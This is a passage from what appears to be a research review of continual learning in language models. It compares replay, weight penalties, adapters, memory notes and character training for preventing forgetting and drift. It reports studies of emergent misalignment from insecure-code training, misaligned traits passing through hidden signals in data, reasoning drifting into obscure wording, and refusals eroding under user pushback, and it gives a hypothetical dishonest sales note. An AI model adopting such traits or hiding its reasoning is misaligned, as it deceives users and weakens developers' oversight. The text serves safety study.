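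In RL, the model's own samples are more often solutions to problems. Shen and colleagues reduced forgetting in RL by replaying correct solutions, and also tested the effect of training order. They saved the successful solutions from an RL run and trained fresh copies of the model on them, either in the original order or shuffled. On programming problems, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters ended 12.4 points below its best accuracy on each problem when trained in the original order, and 4.3 points below when the order was shuffled.

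A live system can mix old solutions into its training data, though it can't shuffle in ones it hasn't found yet. In the supervised experiments, such replay reduced this loss in all six combinations of model and subject, by 0.8 to 6.9 points, but final accuracy rose in only three. Replaying old solutions protects skills the model has practised and doesn't keep it close to human writing.

Replaying examples of assistant behaviour preserves the behaviour a model learned in post-training. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, an open model with 120 billion parameters, that was trained further in Welsh, British culture and the use of a computer terminal. The replay data consisted of Nemotron's own answers to chat prompts, its reasoning traces, and part of the instruction data from its original post-training. These made up 22% of the examples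 but only about 10% of the tokens, because the terminal sessions were very long.

Jupiter-N scored 52.7% on a test of computer terminal tasks, against 43.6% for Nemotron, and 72% against 54% on a small set of science questions in Welsh. Its score on school maths stayed at about 94%. But Drayson did not train a version of the large model without replay, and the training also used a low learning rate and changed only a small set of added weights, so it is unclear how much replay contributed. In trials on a model with 4 billion parameters, adding replay raised the instruction-following score from 86.1% to 88.2%, close to the original model's 88.7%, but the maths score stayed more than four points below the original model's. Other settings also changed between those trials.

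Developers can also replay examples of safe behavior to stop a bad habit from spreading, or repeat the training that gave the assistant its character.

### Errors over many generations

When a model writes its own replay text, each version learns from the one before it, and rare material could gradually disappear. Suppose a developer samples 100,000 texts before each round of training, and the model writes a sea shanty once in 100,000 texts. The chance that the sample contains no shanty is

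(1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 37%.

If each new version wrote shanties exactly as often as they appeared in its sample, the chance that they had disappeared permanently would be 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten.

Real models should lose rare text more slowly than this. Each round starts from the previous weights, and leaving a shanty out of one sample doesn't erase what those weights contain. The KL version of replay also helps, because it uses the old model's probabilities for every possible next token, including tokens missing from the sample.

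*Forgetting in Language Models* includes a short test of such a chain. A model with 2 million parameters learned addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and a second kind of addition, one after another. Before each new task, the researchers froze a copy of the current model and used it to write examples of the earlier tasks. By the last task, the addition examples had passed through three successive copies. The model still solved all the earlier tasks, which it forgot completely when trained without replay.

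This is encouraging but limited evidence, since the chain was short and each problem had one correct answer. A model could lose its less common ways of writing over hundreds of rounds without this kind of test detecting it. A developer could keep errors from building up from copy to copy by always sampling from the original model or by storing a fixed collection of human text. Skills learned after release would still need samples from later versions.

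### Whether replay keeps agents human-like

Replaying human text directly preserves a model's ability to predict human text, but it doesn't necessarily preserve human-like behaviour when the model works as an agent. In the two-weight example, replay held u in place but put no limit on what w learned. Large models have spare capacity, which is why replay interferes little with new learning. That capacity also lets a model keep predicting novels and forum posts as well as ever while it learns quite different behaviour for sessions full of tool calls and error messages.

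Existing assistants already show some of it, since they can write like a base model outside the chat format and like an assistant within it.

The persona selection model gives some reason for optimism about replay. If new training tends to reuse the mechanisms that pretraining built for simulating characters, replay could preserve those mechanisms and make them easier to reuse. Agentic training might then refine a human-like character instead of building something else. But replay doesn't reward this reuse, and a strong reward for an unhuman strategy could still lead the model to learn that strategy.

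The experiments so far don't show whether a model makes decisions as a person would. Bethune and colleagues tracked the loss on web text, and *Forgetting in Language Models* used loss and knowledge tests. Kotha and Liang tested an agent, but they scored its accuracy at navigating websites and replayed assistant conversations for that task. Drayson came closest to testing conduct, with a benchmark of malicious requests to agents. With reasoning switched on, Jupiter-N completed 53.8% of the harmful tasks and the original Nemotron 55.4%, a small improvement in safety.

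Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model on the same agentic work and replaying human text to only one of them. They could then compare each copy's behaviour with people's in situations that neither copy had practised, such as finding a mistake of one's own that nobody else has noticed.

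## Restricting which weights can change

KL penalties and replay let every weight change and use the training objective to keep the model close to its pretraining. A developer can also restrict changes to the weights directly. The mildest method penalizes changes to the weights that matter most for earlier abilities. Parameter isolation freezes most of the model and trains only a small part. The strictest method freezes every weight and stores what the system learns as text.

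### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a penalty that they compare to a set of springs. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) minimizes

L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value after the earlier training, Fᵢ is its importance for the old task, and λ sets the overall strength. Each spring pulls a weight back to its old value, and important weights have stiffer springs.

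To estimate a weight's importance, a developer runs examples of the old task through the old model. For each example, the code computes how fast the answer's log-probability changes with the weight, then squares this rate. The average of the squares is one entry of the Fisher information, a standard measure of how sensitive a model's probabilities are to its weights. A weight that can move without changing any answer's probability has an importance of zero. The sample can be small; in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), 200 images were enough for networks that classify small photographs.

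The same quantity connects EWC to KL divergence. If each weight moves by a small amount dᵢ, then on the old data

KL(old, new) ≈ ½ Σ Fᵢ dᵢ²,

leaving out terms that involve two weights at once. There is no term proportional to dᵢ itself, because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, when the models are identical. The EWC penalty is therefore about λ times the KL divergence from the old model.

EWC approximates a KL limit well only while the model stays close to where it started. For example, suppose a model answers "yes" with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−v)), where v is its only weight. The importance of v is p(1 − p), or 0.09 when p is 0.9. If v falls slightly, so that p drops to 0.88, EWC's formula gives 0.00189 nats and the true KL divergence is 0.00199. If p instead drops to 0.5, the formula gives 0.22 nats and the true divergence is 0.37.

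In the two-weight example from the replay section, the old loss depends only on u, so u has an importance of 1 and w has an importance of 0. EWC holds u in place, lets w move freely, and reaches the same solution as replay without storing any old text. An equal penalty on both weights, with λ = 1, would instead give u = w = 1/3, where the model has forgotten part of the old task and learned only part of the new one.

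Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same difference in a real network that learned to read handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. Penalizing changes to every weight equally reduced forgetting but kept the network from learning the second task properly, while EWC allowed it to learn several tasks. They also trained a network on ten Atari games, scoring each game from 0 (random play) to 1 (at least human level). The network learned to play several games with EWC, but without it, its total score across the ten games never reached 1 because it forgot each game while learning the next.

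EWC adds a quadratic penalty for each new task, so a network that learns for years would presumably become too constrained to learn much. The penalty is also inaccurate because it ignores interactions between weights. For example, if the old loss were (u − w)²/2, changing u and w by the same amount would cause no forgetting, but EWC would still penalize the change.

### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights instead of attaching springs to them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, kept each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and added the product of two thin matrices:

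W = W₀ + BA.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16.8 million values. At rank 16, B is 4096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4096, so together they have 131,072 values, or 0.8% of the number in the full matrix. B starts at zero, so the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the original. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, a small adapter took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for a full copy of the model.

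The adapter reduces the 4,096 numbers entering a layer to 16 and uses those to calculate its change to the output. This limits the kinds of change it can make, but not their size. Multiplying every value in B by 1,000 makes the change 1,000 times larger and leaves the rank at 16. The adapter also acts on every input, and the product of B and A can alter all 16.8 million entries of the matrix.

Much smaller adapters can still have large effects. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) built an update from fixed random matrices and trained only the 13 numbers (26 bytes) that set how much of each matrix to add. Training them with RL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school maths problems from 76% to 91%. Some of this gain may come from how the model presents its answers, since it scored 88.2% without the update in another of the paper's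 evaluations. But across six maths tests, training the 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion parameters.

Supervised fine-tuning of 13 parameters reached only 83% on the school problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training makes a model learn many irrelevant details of its examples, whereas a reward contains little information besides what helps with the task. The number of trained parameters is therefore not a reliable measure of how much a model's behaviour can change, especially with RL.

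### How much adapters forget

*A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) cites several studies that found LoRA strongly robust to forgetting old abilities. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) also found that, when training on a single task, LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, even when both reached the same accuracy on the new task. At high learning rates, however, it forgot more.

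Shuttleworth and colleagues traced the forgetting to new components in the weights. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple components, each of which responds to one pattern in the input with a certain strength. Full fine-tuning mostly adjusts the existing strong components, while LoRA tends to add strong ones unlike any in the original, which they call intruder dimensions. In a Llama 2 model trained on maths, they shrank the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size. This removed a third of the forgetting and reduced accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Shrinking original components of similar strength made the forgetting worse.

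The result reversed when training continued over several tasks. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small model that fills in missing words, on six tasks in turn. After each task, they merged the adapter into the model's weights and started a new one. LoRA forgot earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning at every rank, and the lowest ranks did worst. Each task had added its own intruder dimensions to the weights. RoBERTa is very different from a modern assistant, but the result is relevant because repeated merging is an obvious way to use LoRA for continual learning.

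A single round can also do considerable damage if the new text is unfamiliar. In *Mask the Target*, Xu, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of adapter for Qwen2.5-7B on medical papers. They measured forgetting by perplexity (the exponential of the average next-token loss), which rose by 15% to 20% on Wikipedia text and by 25% to 33% on passages from novels. An 18% rise corresponds to 0.17 nats of extra loss per token. In the version of the model trained as an assistant, the refusal rate shifted by 11 to 16 percentage points, although the training text was about medicine.

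They also compared penalties that a developer can add to LoRA. For a smaller Qwen model learning from maths solutions, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose as follows:

| Penalty | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Equal springs on all trained weights | 32% |
| EWC | 28% |
| KL(original, adapted) | 10% |
| The same KL, leaving out the correct token | 4% |

EWC prevented only about a quarter of the damage, but it was at a disadvantage in this comparison because its importance estimates should come from pretraining data, which no method had access to.

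The last method leaves the correct word out of the KL penalty, so that the penalty doesn't discourage the model from learning it. Suppose the original model gives "insulin" a probability of 66%, "aspirin" 33% and the correct word, "metformin", 1%. After training, the probabilities are 20%, 10% and 70%. The full KL divergence is 1.14 nats, a large penalty for learning the right word. With "metformin" left out, the divergence is zero, because the other two words are still in a ratio of two to one. In the medical experiments, the modified penalty kept perplexity on ordinary English within 2% of the original and the refusal rate within 0.8 points. Xu and colleagues tested it on only one round of training at a time, so it is unclear how well it would work over many.

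### Sparse memory fine-tuning

A LoRA adapter affects every input, whereas sparse memory fine-tuning tries to change only weights that the model uses for the new material and rarely uses for other text. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) uses a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which a pool of a million memory slots replaces part of one layer. Each slot has a key, which determines when the model retrieves the slot, and a value, which is a list of 1,024 numbers. For each token, the model runs four searches, retrieves the 32 slots whose keys fit best in each, and combines their values.

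Updating every slot that the new text retrieves still causes forgetting, because some of those slots do general work such as handling grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore give each slot the score

(share of lookups in the current batch) × ln( (N + 1) / (n + 1) ),

where N is the number of background batches of ordinary web text, here 1,000, and n is the number of those batches that used the slot. A slot that receives 1% of the current lookups but appears in every background batch scores 0.01 × ln(1) = 0. A slot with only 0.1% of the lookups that appears in nine background batches scores 0.001 × ln(1001/10), or about 0.0046, and ranks above it. Training updates the values of the 500 highest-scoring slots and leaves everything else unchanged for that step.

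The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, and tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. Its NaturalQuestions score fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. Part of the difference came from the optimizer, since the sparse method used a simpler one than the other two. But the sparse method still led to less forgetting when all three used the same optimizer, and the other two methods learned less with the simpler one.

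This model had its memory slots from pretraining, which most models lack. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, added slots to an existing assistant with half a billion parameters and trained it on medical exam questions:

| Training | Medical exam | General trivia | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
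| None | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Sparse memory | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

The sparse method forgot almost nothing, but it learned about half as much. A gentler LoRA run that stopped at 36.9% might also have forgotten less, but Gupta and colleagues did not test this. When they replaced parts of the original network with memory instead of adding memory to them, perplexity rose by about 26% and the exam score rose by one point.

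These experiments teach facts, which may suit the method unusually well. In one example from Lin and colleagues, the model needed only 25 slots to learn how long a swimmer's drugs ban had lasted. A habit like flattery would have to appear across many subjects, and the scoring rule avoids the slots that many subjects share. This might stop a bad habit from spreading, but it might equally stop the model from learning a useful general skill.

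### Text memory with frozen weights

At the extreme, a system can learn without changing any weights. *Memento-Skills* (2026) says frozen agents are common because repeatedly updating weights is costly and complex. These agents can instead learn by writing notes about their work and reading them before later tasks.

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an online essay, argues that notes can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. In its example, a model can read a million tokens at once and needs half of them for its current task, which leaves 500,000 for memories. If the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each, it fills this space in 50 days. If it writes only 1,000 tokens a day, the space lasts 500 days. Longer documentation stays on disk for the model to look up. When the developer releases a better model, the new model inherits the notes and condenses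 them. The author is fairly confident of the main claim but had not run an experiment.

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested agents on 97 simulated requests from bank customers, with about 700 policy documents to search. Each agent attempted every request four times and could write a short rule after each attempt. When Mistral Large was told only whether it had succeeded, its success rate was 1.6 times that of the same agent without memory. This rose to 2.6 times when it was also shown the correct actions after a failure. With these corrections, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

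These gains probably overstate how much notes would help with new work, because the agents met the same requests again after seeing the correct actions. All three researchers also work for a company that makes the memory system. Even with corrections, Mistral solved only 22 of the 84 requests it had never solved without memory.

Notes can lose information too. Tablan and colleagues cite a study in which repeated summarizing lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped limits on the agent's behaviour. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) adds that as the collection of notes grows, the agent may retrieve irrelevant ones or apply old lessons where they no longer fit. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* raises the more basic objection that notes may only let a model recombine what it already knows.

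A model with frozen weights gives the same probabilities for the same input, but its saved notes are part of that input. If an AI sales assistant writes the note "hesitant customers buy when told the price goes up tonight", it may be much less honest in its next conversation, although no weight has changed. Text memory therefore doesn't guarantee stable behaviour, but it limits the assistant to things the original model would do after reading some text. People can also read and delete the notes.

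### Removing an adapter

An adapter offers similar protection in one respect. As long as W₀ stays frozen and separate, a developer can remove BA and get the original model back exactly. *Tina* (2025) points out that this lets a developer switch a model's trained reasoning on or off without storing two full models.

An adapted model can behave differently from the original even if the original can be recovered by removing the adapter. Training just thirteen parameters can change how a model solves problems, and small adapters can also produce emergent misalignment. Removing the adapter helps only after someone has noticed the problem, and it doesn't undo what the adapted model has already done.

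Full fine-tuning is reversible too if the developer keeps a copy of the old weights, so the main advantage of adapters is that they take up less storage. Updating a model the size of GPT-3 every five hours for a year would produce about 1,750 versions. Storing them would take about 610 terabytes as full copies, but only 61 gigabytes as adapters of the size Hu and colleagues used.

Merging an adapter into the weights makes the model slightly simpler to run. Hu and colleagues note that a developer can undo the merge by subtracting BA, but rounding can leave the weights slightly changed. With three significant digits, 0.998 + 0.009 becomes 1.01, and subtracting 0.009 gives 1.00 instead of 0.998. Such errors are tiny, but they could build up over hundreds of merges, so keeping a separate copy of W₀ is safer.

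Repeated merging also removes the limit on rank. The sum of two rank-16 updates can have rank 32, and after 256 updates the total change to a 4096 by 4096 matrix can have full rank. At one update every five hours, that takes 53 days. From then on, the model could have moved in any direction that full fine-tuning allows, even though each update was low-rank.

Suppose a model picks up a bad habit in its third update and the company notices after the three hundredth. If the company has kept every version, it can return to the second, but it loses everything the model learned afterwards. Removing only the third adapter is unreliable, because the later adapters were all trained with it in place. If one adapter raises a weight from 0 to 0.8 and the next adds 0.2 to reach the best value of 1, removing the first leaves the weight at 0.2, a value that no training run produced. The habit may also have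 affected the model's later training data and so passed into later adapters.

*ENGRAM* (2026) describes a more cautious way to move an agent's experience from notes into weights. Before deleting a note, the system compares the updated model without the note to the original model with it, to check that the new weights contain the lesson. But once the note is gone, the company can no longer remove the lesson by deleting text.

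Training adapters separately from the same original model keeps them from depending on each other, but they can still interfere when a developer adds them together. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) combined four public adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, covering maths, code, general language and medicine. The merged model lost 10.5 points on school maths and 18.3 on programming. Halving every adapter before adding them restored the maths score, but the programming score remained 6.7 points below the original model's.

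Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend keeping adapters separate, and *S-LoRA* (2023) describes a system that serves thousands of them from one base model. A company could give each customer an adapter and delete one without affecting the others. But separating adapters doesn't limit how far any one of them drifts if it keeps learning from the same customer for a year, and what an adapter learns from one customer doesn't improve the other customers' adapters.

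Adapters also depend on the exact model they were trained for. Aharon and colleagues checked 80 public adapters and found that only 7.5% both matched their stated model and changed it more than negligibly. Adding an adapter made for Llama 3 to a merge on Llama 3.1 roughly doubled the drop in maths performance, to 21.7 points. A company that moves to a new base model would therefore have to retrain its adapters, but text can be reused across models. In Tablan and colleagues' experiment, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 each did better with the other's notes than with none.

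## Whether anchors preserve character as well as skill

Few of the experiments on penalties, replay and adapters measured conduct, and those that did mostly counted refusals of harmful requests. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) similarly criticizes methods against forgetting for aiming to protect learned tasks but not alignment, a model's tendency to act as its developers intend. The best evidence on whether an anchor can preserve character comes from research on emergent misalignment, where training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general.

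### Why emergent misalignment is a hard case

The insecure-code experiment from the background section shows how large the change can be. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 insecure solutions to coding tasks. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, and weaker models hardly changed.

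Refusal tests would have missed most of this, because the insecure-code models typically still refused openly harmful requests. Models that the researchers had trained to comply with such requests did so without becoming broadly misaligned. Chat tests can miss the misalignment too. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers formatted as Python strings, all the insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers, including models that had seemed unaffected when asked ordinary questions. A model that learns mainly from coding sessions could therefore pass a conversational test of its character and still behave badly while coding.

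A tiny change in the weights can cause emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it with a single rank-1 adapter, and in models with only half a billion parameters. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, a rank-1 adapter has 8,192 trained values, about 0.05% as many as the full matrix.

The change in output probabilities can be small as well. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers to one question in a thousand, and training raises this to 20%. The divergence can be as low as

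0.2 ln(0.2/0.001) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.999) ≈ 0.88 nats per response,

or about 0.004 nats per token in a 200-token answer.

Staying close to the base model doesn't solve the problem either. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on the same insecure code. The tuned model answered every question with code, so they put their questions inside a small web application. In that setting, the tuned base model gave misaligned answers more often than the post-trained version did. They treat the exact rates with caution, because a line of code that displays "join my cult" is both insecure and misaligned. But the result rules out assistant training as the source of the problem, and it fits the persona selection model, in which the bad character comes from human text.

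A model could in principle learn to write insecure code and change in no other way. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* finds that models can learn this narrow solution, but that the general one, in which the model becomes broadly misaligned, is more stable and more efficient. Ordinary training therefore tends to lead to the general solution.

### Four defences compared

In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested whether anchors can prevent broad misalignment while still letting the model learn the narrow task. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice, with 5,400 examples of each. Another model then judged Qwen's answers to 24 general questions.

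The first defence was a KL penalty toward the original assistant, computed on the training examples. The second penalized changes in the model's internal activations, measured at every fifth layer. The third, SafeLoRA, is applied after training. It treats the weight difference between the assistant and its base model as a safety direction. Where the new adapter points too far from that direction, it keeps only the part of the adapter that lies along it. The fourth defence mixed in ordinary, harmless chat examples, equal to 5% of the training data.

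The table gives averages over the four harmful datasets, followed by accuracy on two harmless tasks. One is arithmetic with the meanings of the plus and times signs swapped, so that 4 + 2 is 8. In the other, the model answers questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers.

| Defence | Reduction in general misalignment | Narrow bad behaviour, relative to no defence | Swapped arithmetic | Faroese questions |
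|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 30.0% | 41.6% |
| KL penalty | 92% | 49% | 0.0% | 44.6% |
| Activation penalty | 2% | 101% | 29.4% | 39.5% |
| SafeLoRA | 45% | 51% | 28.6% | 43.8% |
| Mixed-in safe examples | 87% | 99% | 29.4% | 43.9% |

The second column of figures matters because a defence could reduce general misalignment simply by preventing the model from learning anything. The KL penalty partly did this, since the model picked up only half as much of the narrow behaviour. In the arithmetic task, the penalty stopped the model from learning at all. It did no harm in Faroese, perhaps because the answers there are extracts from the passage, and the original assistant already copies phrases.

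A weaker penalty may be a better compromise. Kaczér and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.1 for the results above. At 0.01, the model trained on insecure code learned the narrow task fully, and its general misalignment still fell by 73%. They report no result for the swapped arithmetic at that setting.

Safe examples worked almost as well as the KL penalty and did not impair performance on either harmless task, but they made some answers less coherent. After training on harmful security advice, 26% of the model's general answers were incoherent with safe examples, compared with 19% without them. The choice of safe examples also matters. Kaczér and colleagues cite a study in which medical misinformation caused emergent misalignment even when half the training data was sound medical advice.

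Results for a model with 32 billion parameters were similar. The KL penalty reduced general misalignment by 93%, and the safe examples reduced it by 82%, though both figures come from single runs. A variant with on-policy safe examples gave about the same protection with far fewer incoherent answers.

A later version of the paper adds two defences that act on the model's character directly. In preventive steering, the developer adds an "evil" direction to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. The added direction is meant to supply the trait so that the weights don't have to. Preventive steering nearly eliminated general misalignment in the larger model, but in three of the four domains the model also learned almost none of the narrow task. Inoculation prompting puts a sentence such as "You are an evil, malicious assistant" before each training example, so that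 the bad answers fit the instructions and imply less about the assistant's usual character. It reduced general misalignment by 61% to 89%, depending on the domain.

Both of these require the developer to know in advance which bad trait the data might teach. That is a reasonable requirement for a dataset of insecure code, but much less reasonable for a month of ordinary office work, where the reward might favour a fault nobody has thought of.

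The protection may also be temporary. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo and Turner trained a model to give bad medical advice without becoming broadly misaligned, using a KL penalty on questions outside medicine. But as Kaczér and colleagues point out, this narrow model fits its training data less well than the broadly misaligned one, and a little more training without the penalty makes it broadly misaligned too. A company that used such a penalty in one round of continual learning and dropped it in the next might lose most of the benefit.

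Both successful defences keep the model close to an assistant that developers have already made safe, rather than to human text in general. Kaczér and colleagues did not try replaying pretraining documents. Replay might not help much here, because those documents contain bad characters as well as good ones.

### Alignment through a sequence of updates

Character can also change slowly, without any harmful data. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how refusals might erode in a coding assistant that learns from its users. Some users object to a refusal by explaining that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it will gradually learn that it should usually comply when they object. It will then accept requests that it refused during testing, even though nobody has attacked it.

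*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 on harmful answers, then on safe ones, and repeated the pair five times. Safety training worked well each time, and the model's general usefulness declined only modestly. But slightly more unsafe behaviour remained after later rounds of safety training than after earlier ones. The harmful training also became less effective, so the levels of unsafe behaviour after the two kinds of training moved closer together. The researchers suspect that both levels would eventually settle. Five rounds are too few to confirm this, and where the levels settle would matter to a developer.

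*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the more hopeful result that alignment training leaves a trace in a model even after later fine-tuning has weakened the visible behaviour. When the model is trained on alignment data again, it recovers the behaviour much faster than it first learned it. The two findings are compatible, since a quick repair can still leave something behind.

Some researchers have designed methods specifically for keeping values through many updates. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LifeAlign*, start from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. Let r be the margin by which the model favours the preferred response, compared with a reference model, and let σ(r) = 1/(1 + exp(−r)). A standard method, direct preference optimization, minimizes −ln σ(r) for every pair. LifeAlign uses

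loss = −(1 − σ(r))² ln σ(r).

The extra factor is 0.78 when r is −2 and 0.014 when r is 2, so pairs the model gets wrong affect training far more than pairs it already gets right. The method also replays old pairs from a buffer. After each task, it adds 20% of the new pairs to the buffer and discards the oldest ones once the buffer is full.

LifeAlign then edits the change in weights before making it permanent. It protects what earlier updates stored by splitting the change into a part along the directions of those updates and a part at right angles to them, then shrinking only the first part. If earlier updates all moved the weights along the first of two axes, a new change of (3, 4) might become (1.5, 4).

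Li and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on a sequence of six alignment tasks. But the design has two weaknesses for a model that never stops learning. First, it does not shrink the part at right angles, so the total distance from the original model can keep growing. Second, a buffer that discards its oldest examples will eventually lose its examples of the values the model learned first, which are presumably the values its developer tested most carefully. The developer could fix the second problem by reserving part of the buffer for those examples.

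An anchor on values can also hinder changes to those values that the developer wants. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, notes that the target of alignment moves as laws, norms and known faults change. It writes the objective as a loss on current preferences plus a penalty for departing from earlier aligned versions of the model. If a company wants to correct an assistant that has always been too deferential to doctors, the penalty will discourage that correction as well as unwanted changes. The developer therefore has to decide which parts of the old character to keep.

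### The language of written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. RL often scores only the answer, so the reward does nothing to keep the working in ordinary human language.

DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 models describes R1-Zero, which the company trained by RL directly from a base model, without examples of reasoning to imitate. The model's reasoning became hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. The training did include a KL penalty, but its coefficient was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps, or about 25 times over roughly 10,000 steps. The penalty didn't keep the reasoning in one language, but it was far too loose to show what a strict one would do.

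For R1 itself, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. In a comparison on a smaller model, the language became steadily less consistent without this reward and stayed stable with it. Maths scores were about the same either way, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people found the result easier to read.

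A reward like DeepSeek's can't detect when a model uses English words in strange ways. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published passages from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Words such as "disclaim", "vantage" and "overshadow" recur in them, often with no clear meaning. DeepSeek's measure would not penalize these words because they are all English.

A strong KL penalty toward a model that writes normal English should discourage such passages, because the reference would give them a low probability. But it could also prevent the model from learning to reason better. Kaczér and colleagues ran a small RL trial in which Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to write out its thinking on school maths problems:

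| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| RL without a KL penalty | 91% |
| RL, β = 0.1 | 88% |
| RL, β = 0.3 | 78% |
| RL, β = 1 | 61% |
| RL with safe examples mixed in | 89–94% |

With the strongest penalty, the model scored slightly lower after training than before. The trial used only 1,000 training problems and didn't measure how natural the reasoning sounded, so the right value of beta for keeping reasoning natural remains unknown. Penalizing only changes in the style of the reasoning might reduce performance less, but a developer would first need a way to separate style from content.

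Readable reasoning is also only one part of a human-like character. A model could explain a dishonest plan in perfectly good English.

### Repeating character training before each release

A developer could restore the assistant's character at regular intervals instead of limiting all change. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests giving a continually learning model a small amount of character training each day before redeploying it. The essay takes the release cycle from a post by Jackson and colleagues at Cursor and adds the character training, which the post doesn't describe.

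Character training teaches a model a chosen set of traits. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes a three-stage method. The developer writes a constitution describing the character, trains the model on pairs of responses so that it learns to prefer one to the other, and then trains it on synthetic text in which it reflects on itself. The researchers did this for eleven personas in three small open models. Most other work of this kind happens inside the large companies, which had published little of it as of mid-2026, according to the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* (2026).

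A simple model shows why repetition could work. Suppose each round of work moves some trait, such as honesty, one unit away from its target, and each dose of character training removes a fraction c of the gap. If x is the gap left after a dose, then after the next round it is

(1 − c)(x + 1).

The gap stops growing at x = (1 − c)/c, where c is the fraction of the gap that each dose removes. If each dose removes 10%, honesty settles nine units from its target, however long the model keeps learning. At 50%, it settles one unit away. A moving KL reference gives no such limit, whereas the constitution is a fixed target unless someone rewrites it.

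The real value of c might change over time. Faster recovery after earlier alignment training would raise it, while the growing residue reported in *The Art of (Mis)alignment* would lower it. Nobody appears to have published a series of updates long enough to show which effect is larger.

A small amount of training data on beneficial traits can have broad effects, at least within one training run. OpenAI mixed a small fraction of such data into otherwise standard RL and compared the result with models that had the same starting point and amount of compute. *Thousand-dimensional structure* reports that the mixture improved results on 44 of 53 alignment evaluations unlike the training data. The same review cites work in which explaining to Claude why its guidelines exist worked better than showing it examples of compliance.

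Character training done in conversation may not carry over to other work. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise* describes a classifier used to identify which of ten personas had written a text. It scored 0.86 to 0.94 out of 1 on chat responses, but only 0.29 to 0.55 on emails that the same models wrote while acting as agents, which was still better than for models without the character training. An agent's daily character training and the tests before each release would therefore both need to include the kind of work the agent does.

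If the current model writes the examples for its own character training, it could pass on faults it has already acquired. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports an experiment in which a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but a second model trained on the rest could still become misaligned. This happens when the two models share a starting point, as successive versions of a continual learner do. Reading the examples would not reveal the problem, so it would be safer to have the original, tested model write them.

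A base model can write as a tired nurse, a bigot or a seventeenth-century preacher, and a KL penalty toward it keeps all of these characters available without favouring any of them. Repeated character training favours one character and, even if it works well, need not preserve the others. An assistant could remain honest and kind for years while its fiction grew more uniform and it became less able to reproduce how unpleasant people talk.

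The chosen character also includes only the traits in its description. A constitution might list honesty and care but omit that people usually hesitate before doing something they can't undo. The assistant may have learned that hesitation from human text without anyone intending it. If rewards for speed wear it away, daily training on honesty and care might not bring it back. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* calls for character training that is harder to override, even by direct fine-tuning, which would help preserve the listed traits but not the others.

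## Why developers weaken or drop the anchors

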